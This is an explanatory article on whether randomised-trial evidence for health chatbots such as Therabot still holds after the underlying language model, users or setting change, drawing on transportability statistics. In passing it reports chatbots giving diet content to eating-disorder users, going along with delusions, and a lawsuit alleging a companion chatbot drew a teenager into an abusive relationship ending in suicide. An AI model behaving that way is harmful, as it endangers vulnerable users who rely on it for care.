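# Does trial evidence for a health chatbot hold when its underlying model changes?

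## What a health chatbot trial tests, and what can change afterwards

A health chatbot is a computer program that talks with people about their health. Some give information or help a person decide whether to see a doctor. Others offer something closer to treatment, such as leading a person with depression through the exercises of cognitive behavioural therapy. In 2025 almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to an AI chatbot for advice on their mental health, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by that date, though some companies report testing theirs in randomised trials. Such a trial tests the product as it was during the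 study, and the language model that writes its replies may no longer be in use by the time the results appear.

### The trial

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives a treatment, so that the two groups differ at the start only by luck. The average treatment effect is the difference the treatment makes to the outcome, averaged over everyone in the trial. Researchers estimate it by comparing the two groups' average outcomes. For depression, the outcome is often a score on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. The comparison group is often a wait-list control, whose members receive the treatment only after the trial period.

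Suppose a company builds a depression chatbot called Tern and tests it on 400 adults, putting half of them on a waiting list. Both groups begin with an average score of 14 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Eight weeks later, the Tern group averages 8 and the waiting group 11. The Tern group improved by six points and the waiting group by three, so the estimated effect of Tern is three points. To compare this with trials that used other questionnaires, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is five points, the effect size, written d, is 0.6.

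The three-point benefit is an average, and some users may have got worse. The trial also compared Tern with waiting, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from just having something that answers.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

How much can change after a trial depends on how the chatbot produces its replies. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree or matches keywords to choose among replies that its makers wrote in advance. A generative chatbot composes each reply with a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, by Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues, places a third type between the two, which uses machine learning to interpret free text but still picks its answer from a limited list. A tester can read every reply on such a list before any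 patient does, but can't read every reply a generative chatbot might compose.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of depression and anxiety trials, describes rule-based programs that fail to understand unusual or ambiguous messages and fall back on generic comfort. Companies have moved away from these scripted programs. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* lists Wysa and Woebot among the well-known ones. Wysa has since added generative AI inside a fixed framework, and Woebot's owner closed its app in 2025.

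Research papers label chatbots inconsistently. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that one review classified Woebot as retrieving stored replies while another classified it as AI-driven. Readers therefore cannot tell from the words "AI chatbot" in an older trial's title whether a language model wrote anything the patients read. This matters because a scripted chatbot stays the same treatment as long as its script is unchanged, but there is no such guarantee for a generative one.

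### The layers of a generative product

Patients use a configuration, which is the whole product as deployed, and never a language model on its own. Several organisations may contribute to the configuration.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Writes the replies | The supplier, often a separate company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the model by further training, for example on therapy conversations | The maker of the chatbot chooses the examples; the supplier often runs the training |
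| Instructions | Tell the model its role, tone and limits before the user's first message | The maker |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents, web pages or patient records for the model to use | The maker, though others write much of the material |
| Safety filters | Check messages and replies, block some and may raise an alarm | The maker, the supplier and any hosting company, each with its own |
| Interface | Displays the conversation, sends reminders, collects questionnaires | The maker |
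| Human supervision | Staff read conversations or respond to alarms | The maker, or the clinic that offers the product |

In practice, a chatbot's maker rarely controls everything that shapes its answers. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a model from an outside supplier may influence what the product refuses to discuss, its content policies and the format of its answers. The maker's instructions are added on top of these influences. Flathers and colleagues describe a chain in which five different organisations supply the training data, base model, fine-tuning, computing infrastructure and instructions. The assembled product can still give harmful advice even if each organisation follows good practice.

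The company that hosts a model can also change it in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply to the same model.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its underlying model, but the configuration still varies. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put patients' questions to GPT-5.3 by three routes: ordinary ChatGPT; ChatGPT Health, a mode for personal health questions; and the programming interface (API) that developers and most researchers use. The instructions, context, tools and safeguards around the model may differ between routes, and OpenAI does not document all of them publicly. The health mode failed to switch on for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health. A parent who asks about a child may therefore be using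 a different configuration from a patient who asks about herself.

The FDA counts human supervision among the factors that determine a product's benefits and risks. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, includes separate questions about chatbots that work with a clinician and chatbots that work alone.

### How the model changes

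Changing any layer of the product creates a new version of it. When the model changes, it matters a lot who makes the change and whether the chatbot's maker learns of it in time to run a test.

Sometimes the maker deliberately swaps the model for a newer one that is cheaper or better. The maker then knows the date and can test beforehand, but the people who hold the evidence may work elsewhere and not know about the change. Flathers and colleagues recount the case of Tessa, a chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association that began as a rule-based program. A later upgrade added generative AI, allegedly without the researchers' knowledge, and Tessa then gave users diet content.

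A chatbot maker can keep using the tested model only until the supplier retires it. Suppliers commonly offer models as dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which should always lead to the same model, and as aliases, which lead to whichever model the supplier currently assigns. Careful makers choose the snapshot, but OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for this one, sixteen months after the date in its name. If a trial began on the snapshot's first day, recruited for six months, treated and followed its patients for five, and took another six to publish, the product it described would no longer be running by the time the results appeared.

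When a base model is shut down, the models fine-tuned from it shut down too. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also stop its remaining self-serve customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. A developer who used self-serve fine-tuning to teach a chatbot its manner from therapy transcripts cannot simply repeat that training on the successor model.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) checked the documents of five suppliers and one host, and could compare promised with actual notice in two cases, a GPT-4.1 snapshot from OpenAI and a model from the French company Mistral. Both suppliers had promised six months and gave three. If a chatbot maker has three months' notice and the trial runs for eight weeks, about five weeks remain for all the other work the trial requires.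 None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable.

A silent update is harder to plan for because the model changes under the same name and its users get no notice. Suppliers announce some of these changes, but not always where a chatbot's maker would look. Abraham and Bucknall report that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In October 2026 Google's changelog recorded that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini observes that the model's responses did not disclose the change, so a maker who missed the changelog would have believed the old model was still answering. Abraham and Bucknall also examined nine suppliers and found that none let an external party verify that the model on offer was the one in its published safety evaluation.

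The system around a model can also change while the model itself stays the same. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Facchini found both examples in the companies' own documentation. For a user with depression, a new filter could matter more than a new model if it cuts off a conversation about suicide that the old configuration would have passed to a nurse. Abraham and Bucknall include undisclosed changes of this kind in their definition of silent updates, which is broader than the one above.

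The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a different reply does not necessarily mean the version is new. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises repeated runs. A trial tests the range of replies that one version tends to give. A change of model matters to the trial's findings to the extent that it shifts that range in ways that affect patients.

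### Three directions of transfer

Trial evidence may have to apply to a new model version, new users or a new setting. McKinney and colleagues recommend precautions that roughly match these changes: fixing the model version during an evaluation; analysing results separately by age group, sex, race and ethnicity; and testing at sites other than the one where developers built the system.

In practice the three often occur together. Suppose Tern's trial ran on a dated snapshot, in two clinics, with adults aged 25 to 60 who had moderate depression. A nurse at each clinic read the conversations the safety filter flagged and phoned anyone who stopped doing the exercises. A year later, the supplier retires the snapshot and the company moves Tern to the successor model. A health insurer then offers Tern to all its adult members, including 18-year-olds and people with severe depression, and has no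 nurse monitoring them.

After eight weeks, the insurer finds that its members' PHQ-9 scores have fallen by six points on average, the same as in the trial's Tern group. Without a waiting group, the insurer can't tell how much of that fall Tern caused. People who start with severe symptoms have more room to improve, and many sign up when they feel at their worst. Perhaps scores would have fallen by five points without Tern, in which case its effect would be one point, compared with three in the trial.

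Testing the new model in the old clinics would also not show how well it works for the insurer's members. Suppose the new model is more agreeable and presses users less to do their exercises. In the clinics, a nurse telephones people and they do the exercises anyway, so a trial there finds the new model as good as the old one. Nobody telephones the insurer's members, so the same change removes most of the benefit for them. The loss comes from combining the new model with a setting that has no phone calls. A trial of the new model in the clinics and a trial of the old model among the members could therefore both give correct, reassuring results and still miss it. Statisticians study when an effect measured in one situation can be used to calculate the effect in another, a problem they call transportability.

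### Benefit and harm

The discussion so far has concerned Tern's average benefit, but a chatbot that helps people on average can still gravely harm a few. Flathers and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which therapy from a generative chatbot outperformed a wait-list for depression. They also mention reports of users who developed delusions, and a lawsuit which alleges that a companion chatbot drew a teenager into an abusive relationship that resulted in suicide. These incidents don't refute the study, which concerned a different product, but an improvement in average depression scores doesn't rule out such harm. GAO lists potential harm and unproven effectiveness as separate challenges.

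One reason to keep the questions apart is that a trial can be large enough to show a benefit but too small to reveal a rare harm. If Tern caused serious harm to one user in a thousand, there would be about a four-in-five chance of no cases in a trial that gave it to 200 people, even though the three-point benefit would be clear.

A change of model can also make a chatbot more helpful in one respect and more harmful in another. A warmer model might keep more people doing their exercises but also go along with a delusion that the old model would have questioned. Even one safety function can fail in two ways. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's discussion paper, which raises concerns about tools that send too few people to urgent care and tools that send too many. A maker who shows that the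 PHQ-9 benefit persists with a new model therefore still needs to check whether the harms have changed.

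## When a measured effect can be carried over: the theory

The insurer in the Tern example would offer the chatbot to different people from those in the trial, with a different model and no nurse. The difference in people is the easiest to deal with. If the product stays the same, statisticians can often use the old trial to calculate its effect in new users, and they have worked out fairly exactly when this is justified. A new model is harder because nobody in the trial used it.

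### New users, same chatbot

Suppose a trial compares a depression chatbot with a waiting list in people with moderate or severe depression. The chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 5 points more than waiting does in the moderate group, and by 2 points more in the severe group. Moderate cases make up 70% of the trial, so the average effect is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 points. A hospital clinic is considering the same chatbot, but only 30% of its patients have moderate depression and the rest have severe depression. If the chatbot helps each group as much as it did in the trial, the clinic should expect a smaller average effect of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 points, because more of its patients are in the group that benefits less.

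Severity is an effect modifier in this example, and the calculation reweights the trial's results to match the clinic's mix of severity. In general:

target effect = Σₓ effect(x) × share of x in the target population

Each x is one kind of user, effect(x) is the effect the trial found in users of that kind, and Σₓ means adding up over all the kinds. A kind can combine several characteristics, such as severe depression, age under 30 and no medication.

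*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists five conditions for this calculation. Three concern the trial: the treatment must be well defined, the groups must be comparable, and every kind of participant must have had a chance of receiving each treatment. A properly randomised trial of a well-defined treatment should meet these three. The other two concern the step from the trial to the target population, and randomisation does not help to meet them.

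One condition is that participants and target users with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average outcome under each treatment. To carry over only the effect, it is enough that the average effect would be the same for these people. In practice, researchers need to have measured every effect modifier whose distribution differs between the two groups. Dahabreh and colleagues call this condition strong and untestable, so researchers have to defend it using knowledge of the illness and the treatment. For example, people who volunteer for a chatbot trial have agreed to weeks of questionnaires and may be more willing to do therapy exercises than the average patient. If willingness increases the benefit and nobody recorded it, reweighting by severity won't correct the resulting error.

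The other condition is that the trial included every kind of target user. If the trial had enrolled only moderate cases, as Tern's did, the clinic could fill in only part of the sum: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × an unknown number. If the chatbot could change severely depressed people's scores by anything from a 2-point worsening to a 5-point improvement, the clinic's average improvement could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 points. A regression model would still give a single figure for the severe cases by extending the trend among milder ones, but that figure would depend on the shape the analyst assumed for the trend.

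A trial's result can sometimes extend to people its entry rules excluded. Dahabreh and colleagues mention trials that recruit only in certain places. Their results can extend to people elsewhere if location makes no difference once the analysis accounts for other characteristics. Tern's trial admitted nobody under 25, so anyone who applies its result to 18-year-olds has to argue that age doesn't change the effect among people who are equally depressed.

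Whether something counts as an effect modifier also depends on how researchers express the effect. Suppose 20% of a trial's waiting group recover and 30% of its chatbot group do, a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. In a clinic where 8% recover while waiting, we would expect 18% to recover with the chatbot if the difference stays the same, but 12% if the ratio does. Both cannot stay the same when the recovery rate without treatment differs. *Transporting*, an introduction for epidemiologists, says that researchers used to extrapolate to other populations by assuming constant ratios. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) gives that practice a formal basis. It considers a population where everyone still receives the control treatment and assumes that relative effects are the same for people with the same characteristics.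 In the example, the 8% would come from the clinic's own records.

### Selection diagrams

Demographers have used reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask what justifies assuming that effect(x) is the same in two places. In their example, researchers want to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment's effect depends on age, the researchers should reweight by age.

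Now suppose that neither city recorded age, and the researchers have only a language proficiency score, which has no influence on the outcome but tends to rise with age. The scores differ between the cities. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by the score would introduce an error. If the scores differ because the ages do, the result needs correcting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability depends on causes and cannot be determined from the statistics alone.

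The same problem could arise with a chatbot if an insurer noticed that its members write shorter messages than the trial's participants did. The members might be more severely depressed, or they might type on phones while the participants used keyboards. If severity changes the benefit and the typing device does not, the trial result needs reweighting only if the members are more severely depressed.

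Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams are a way of writing down such explanations. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a square with an arrow to every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. For the hospital clinic the diagram is:

□ → severity → PHQ-9 score ← chatbot

The square shows that depression severity differs between the clinic and the trial. The lack of a square pointing to the PHQ-9 score is a claim that equally depressed people respond to the chatbot the same way in both places. Anyone who relies on the diagram has to defend that claim.

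Reweighting is justified if the trial recorded pre-treatment characteristics that together block every path from a square to the outcome. In the clinic's diagram, severity blocks the only path. But if the clinic's patients also filled in the questionnaire differently from the trial's participants, for example because a doctor would read their answers, the researcher would have to add a square pointing directly at the PHQ-9 score. Severity could not block that path, so reweighting would no longer justify the 2.9 points.

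The method also derives formulas for more complicated diagrams, including some that use a variable the treatment itself changes, and it shows which measurements researchers can skip. Some diagrams allow no formula, and in the extreme case where squares point to every variable, the old trial is of no use. The method assumes that the researcher knows where the two populations might differ, and it allows for the worst case, in which any variable may modify the effect. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of applied studies, lists later work that needs only some of the mechanisms to match. Its developers tried it on trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal.

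### Estimation and sensitivity analysis

The calculation can be done by hand for two levels of severity, but with ten characteristics most combinations would contain no participants, so researchers need a statistical model. Dahabreh and colleagues describe three approaches. An outcome model predicts scores from people's characteristics, separately for each arm of the trial. The researcher then applies both predictions to everyone in a sample from the target population and averages the difference. Weighting models who joined the trial and gives more weight to participants who more closely resemble the people outside it. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

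The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the trial in the severity example had 400 participants, 280 would have moderate depression and 120 severe. To match the clinic, each moderate case gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 and each severe case 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. By the usual approximation, the weighted trial is about as informative as an unweighted one with 227 people.

Dahabreh and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. In one scenario, about 200 of 2,000 people joined a trial, and those who stood to gain more were more likely to join. The true effect among non-participants was about 0.9, and the trial's estimate was too high by 0.77. The outcome model and the doubly robust estimators removed almost all of this error. Weighting removed most or all of it, but even its more stable form had a variance about 15 times that of the outcome model.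 In these simulations, the researchers had measured all the effect modifiers and chosen the right models.

Their real example compared heart surgery plus medication with medication alone. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to randomisation and 1,319 declined, and the study recorded the characteristics of both groups. Among trial participants, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For those who declined, the estimated reduction ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the method. All the confidence intervals included zero. The two groups were similar, so there was little difference to correct for. A chatbot maker who moves from supervised clinics to an app store would face a much larger difference between the two groups of users, and would probably have recorded less about the new ones.

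*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes checks for important missing information that compare people on the same treatment inside and outside the study. If the clinic's untreated patients improve much less than equally depressed people on the trial's waiting list, some unrecorded characteristic probably differs between the groups, though it may or may not modify the effect.

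Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general method in which the researcher specifies how far people in the trial and the target population might still differ after the adjustment. In the clinic, if patients gained 1 point less than participants of the same severity, the estimate would fall from 2.9 to 1.9. A clinic that considers 1.5 points worthwhile would still adopt the chatbot.

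These methods have spread beyond statistics journals. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology. Its authors include staff of the FDA and of NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund.

### A new version is a different treatment

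Degtiar and Rose identify four kinds of difference that can prevent a study's result from carrying over to a target population: differences in people, setting, treatment and outcome measurement. Most of the methods they review correct only for differences in people and assume the other three are absent. One formal condition for carrying over an effect is that people in the study and the target population receive the same treatment, or at least that any variation in the treatment does not affect the outcome.

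A chatbot with a new underlying model does not automatically meet this condition. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), on AI systems that analyse studies, counts even an edited prompt as a new version. The replies of a single version can vary without breaking the condition. Degtiar and Rose note that the treatment may vary as long as the variation has the same distribution in both populations. Two groups using one version of a chatbot would satisfy that.

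Reweighting can't turn evidence about the old version into evidence about the new one, because any weighted average of the effect(x) values measured under the old model is still an effect of the old model. Suppose a new model makes the chatbot from the severity example useless, so that its effect is 0 in both moderate and severe cases. The calculation for the clinic would still give 2.9 points. No choice of weights could give less than 2, the smaller of the two effects in the trial.

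Statisticians faced the problem of treatments that come in different versions long before language models. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery by different surgeons. A trial can estimate the average effect of being assigned to surgery without recording who operated, but that average depends on the mix of surgeons in the study. If the best surgeon retires, the published average no longer describes the effect to expect for future patients. To estimate one surgeon's results, researchers need to know who operated on whom and account for any tendency of some surgeons to take harder cases.

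A mid-trial model update creates such a mix. If half the users receive a version with an effect of 4 points and half receive a version with an effect of 1 point, the trial will correctly measure an average effect of 2.5 points, but neither version has that effect. Everyone who starts after the trial gets the second version, with its effect of 1 point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends pinning the model version, as McKinney and colleagues do, and treats the findings as information about one configuration.

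An update need not change the effect. VanderWeele and Hernán call versions irrelevant if each person would have the same outcome whichever version they received. This may hold for one outcome and not another. A new model might leave depression scores unchanged but respond differently to a suicidal message. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), on trials of a tutoring system for schools, argues that a software update need not create an entirely new intervention. Models and interfaces change quickly, but functions such as practice and feedback may stay the same, and the teaching intention behind them may last even longer. Some researchers similarly argue that the evidence for a chatbot applies to the principles of the therapy. They may be right about a given update, but the old trial has no data that could confirm this.

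There is still a way to use the old trial. Hernán and VanderWeele also studied when an experiment with one version of a compound treatment can predict the effect of another. Pearl and Bareinboim treat this question as a special case of their own theory. The squares in their selection diagrams can mark differences between two versions of a treatment as well as between two cities, so the researcher has to say which steps between the chatbot and recovery the new model might alter.

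### The route through mediators

A mediator is something the treatment changes that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose a depression chatbot works by getting people to complete therapy exercises. In the trial of the old version, 60% of users complete them. Completers improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9, while other users and the control group improve by 2. The average improvement with the chatbot is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points, so the effect is 4.4 − 2 = 2.4 points.

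The company then changes the model. Before starting another long trial, it gives the new version to a few hundred similar people and finds that 40% complete the exercises. If completers still improve by 6 points and the others by 2, the average improvement is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 points and the predicted effect is 1.6 points. The company can make this prediction without waiting to see whether anyone's depression improves.

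Pearl and Bareinboim derive the formula behind this prediction:

average outcome with the new version = Σ_z average outcome at z with the old version × share of new-version users at z

Here z is a level of the mediator, which in the example is either completing the exercises or not. Their illustration resembles a software update because it involves one place at two times. An early study finds that a biological marker such as cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers then find new ways to alter the marker, and researchers want to know what a treatment will do under the changed conditions. The formula combines the old relation between marker and disease with new measurements of the marker.

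The prediction assumes that, among people with the same completion status, the version makes no further difference to the outcome. In a selection diagram, this allows an arrow from the version's square to completion but not to the PHQ-9 score. The assumption would fail if, for example, the new model accepted a one-line answer to an exercise where the old one would have prompted the user for more. Suppose people still complete the exercises, but completers now improve by only 4 points. The true effect is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 − 2 = 0.8 points, half the predicted 1.6.

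The prediction can also be too low. A warmer model might comfort people who never do an exercise, and they might improve by 3 points as a result. The effect would then be 2.2, and part of it would not come through the exercises. Statisticians call that part a direct effect, and the part that comes through the exercises, the mediator, an indirect effect. *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations* (2019) develops ways to estimate both in a population other than the one studied.

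A less obvious problem is that people decide for themselves whether to complete the exercises. Perhaps a third of the old completers were recovering anyway and would have improved by 6 points without the exercises. If these are the people who stop under the new model, they still improve by 6, and the effect remains 2.4. Completing the exercises helps those who continue as much as before, but the non-completers now include people who were getting better on their own. To avoid this error, researchers have to record what influences both completion and recovery, such as how someone's symptoms were changing before the trial, and apply the formula separately to people who are alike in those respects.

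| Situation | Share completing | Completers improve by | Others improve by | Controls improve by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, measured in the trial | 60% | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| New version, as predicted | 40% | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| New version, exercises help less | 40% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| New version, non-completers get more comfort | 40% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| New version, people who were recovering anyway stop completing | 40% | 6 | 3.3 | 2 | 2.4 |

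The company sees the same 40% in all four new-version rows. To tell the rows apart, it needs outcome data or good reasons to rule some of them out. Measuring more mediators, such as the time people spend on each exercise, may help if together they capture every way the model affects recovery. This is part of the general problem of validating surrogates, which means checking whether a quick measurement predicts recovery well enough to replace it.

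For some medical AI the assumption is much easier to defend. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers programs that flag patients at high risk, for instance of breast cancer, so that doctors can offer them an extra scan. The program affects a patient only through the decision that follows the flag. If the old and new programs flag the same woman, she gets the same scan, so her result from the old trial counts as evidence about the new program. Researchers need to recruit only enough new patients to cover the cases where the programs disagree.

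How much recruitment this saves depends on how often the two programs flag the same patients. Across pairs of programs, the older one had also flagged between 2.5% and 64.8% of the patients whom the new one rated in the top 5% for risk. The lowest figure came from two breast cancer programs trained to predict different things. In simulated breast cancer screening studies, reusing the old data cut recruitment by 46.6%. Nercessian and colleagues set conditions for reusing data, including that doctors act on the flags and that the patients, the outcome measurements and the care after a flag stay comparable between trials.

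Generative chatbots cannot be matched so simply, because their output is a conversation and two models will rarely produce the same one. Researchers also cannot rerun old conversations with the new model as they can rerun old scans. They could have the new model answer a participant's first message, but the participant wrote the second message in response to the old model. Researchers do not know what the participant would have written to the new model, or whether he or she would have stayed in the conversation.

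### A new setting changes both users and treatment

Moving a chatbot from a clinic to an insurer's app changes who uses it, because people who find an app themselves differ from people whom a doctor refers. The move often changes the treatment too. For example, Tern without its nurse is a new version, even if the underlying model is the same. Reweighting can adjust for the change in users, but removing the nurse, like any other change of version, requires evidence from mediators or new outcome data.

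*Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) combines the two corrections in a study of treatment for opioid addiction. The trial compared naltrexone injections with buprenorphine-naloxone. Starting naltrexone is hard because patients must first go without opioids for days. The trial paid participants for their time and gave them more contact with staff than usual. Within 21 days, 66% of those assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine-naloxone had started it. In another trial, only 47% started naltrexone and only 73% started buprenorphine-naloxone.

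Ross and colleagues wanted to know what would happen in ordinary care, represented by 409,293 admissions to US detoxification facilities. The records contained patients' characteristics but not whether they started the medication they were assigned. The researchers therefore multiplied the trial's rate of starting by an assumed factor, δ, and repeated the calculation for different values. With δ = 1, people start as often as in the trial, and with δ = 0.5, half as often.

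The same calculation works for a chatbot. If 60% of users completed their exercises when a nurse telephoned them, and the company guesses that δ is two-thirds without her, completion falls to 40%. The effect then drops from 2.4 to 1.6 points by the mediator formula, as it did with the new model. The company can't estimate δ without data from the new setting, but it can calculate how low δ would have to be before the chatbot stopped being worthwhile.

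In the opioid trial, the risk of relapse was 9.7 percentage points higher with naltrexone. Adjusting for the different patients in ordinary care raised this to 31.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 61.5. Halving the rate at which patients started each medication raised it only slightly further, to 34.1. The mix of patients mattered more here than the lower rate of starting. But the intervals are so wide that the data support the direction of the difference much better than its size.

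Ross and colleagues assume that the trial's extra care affected relapse only by helping people start their medication. For Tern, the equivalent assumption is that the nurse's calls help only by getting people to do their exercises. But a lonely person might feel better just because somebody phoned. If so, completers without a nurse would improve by less than 6 points, and the figure of 1.6 would be too high.

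The new setting can also change what the chatbot is compared with. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a control condition can have versions too. Tern's trial compared it with waiting, but some of the insurer's members may already discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot. If people without Tern improve by 3 points instead of 2, the effect falls from 1.6 points to 0.6, even though Tern's users improve as much as before.

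When the model and the setting change together, multiplying the separate corrections assumes that the new model reduces completion by the same proportion with a nurse as without one. If the new model reduces completion to two-thirds of its former level, and losing the nurse does the same, then 60% × ⅔ × ⅔ gives 27% completion and an effect of about 1.1 points. But with the more agreeable model described earlier, the nurse's calls made up for the model's lack of pressure, and without them completion might fall to 10% and the effect to 0.4 points. To find out, the company would have to count completions among people who use the new model in the new setting.

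## Randomised trials of generative mental-health chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative mental-health chatbot tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire have been developing since 2019. Valley News (2026), a local newspaper, calls it the first generative chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Its developers have named the models they tested, which makes it a useful case for examining what happens when models change.

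### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot Therabot and 104 to a wait list. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to talk to it. The group could then use it for another four weeks without prompts.

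Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depressive symptoms in the Therabot group fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%. These figures describe change within one group, so the comparison with the wait list is more informative. Therabot users improved more than the wait-list group in all three conditions at both four and eight weeks. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper about a different chatbot, cites effect sizes from 0.627 to 0.903 for the trial. If the standard deviation were five points, as in the Tern example, these effect sizes would mean a benefit of about 3 to 4.5 points.

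About 95% of the group used Therabot at least once. On average, these users sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours with it, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions. They rated their therapeutic alliance, the trust and cooperation between patient and therapist, about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy do. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that he suspected this bond was one reason Therabot helped.

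If he is right, the alliance is a mediator, and a new model could alter it. Jacobson's team trained Therabot to keep a professional distance. When a user declares love for it, Therabot should ask what prompts the feeling and not declare love in return. A new model that kept this distance less reliably might get even higher alliance ratings but be a worse therapist.

Jacobson told Hepburn that the team also monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time. Among about 100 users, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Therabot and researchers who were ready to step in. Jacobson expects later trials to keep some human oversight but rely more on software that classifies risk, a change that would make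 Therabot a new version.

Jacobson also described the results as comparable to the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so this comparison relies on other studies, whose patients may have differed. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials include an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

### The models behind Therabot

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of chatbot designs, describes Therabot as a combination of Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, two models whose weights anyone can download, rather than a rented model such as GPT. Therabot's developers fine-tuned them on expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy using quantised low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Much of Therabot's behaviour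 therefore comes from the general-purpose models underneath, and the developers would have to repeat the training to use a newer model.

No supplier can withdraw these two models the way OpenAI retires a snapshot, because copies exist outside the companies that made them. According to Valley News, Dartmouth runs Therabot on servers it controls, so the team could in principle keep running the tested version indefinitely. Jacobson mentions no change of model during the trial, but he told Hepburn that the models change over time and that this lets the team improve Therabot. He also said that Llama 2 had gone through major revisions since the trial.

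Jacobson argued that Therabot's behaviour stays similar from model to model because the training data stay the same, and that the models differ most in intellectual capacity. This comes close to saying that the versions are irrelevant in VanderWeele and Hernán's sense. His argument is plausible for tone and technique, which the models learn from the transcripts. But he cited no comparison of patients' outcomes under two versions, and a trial of one version against a wait list can't provide one.

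It is also unclear which model Therabot now runs on. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Valley News in August 2026 that the team had trained its own model from scratch. That conflicts with Jacobson's account of the trial, unless Heinz meant a later model or was loosely describing fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch would share no weights with Falcon or Llama 2, so the case for treating it as the same chatbot would depend entirely on the training data and the design around the model.

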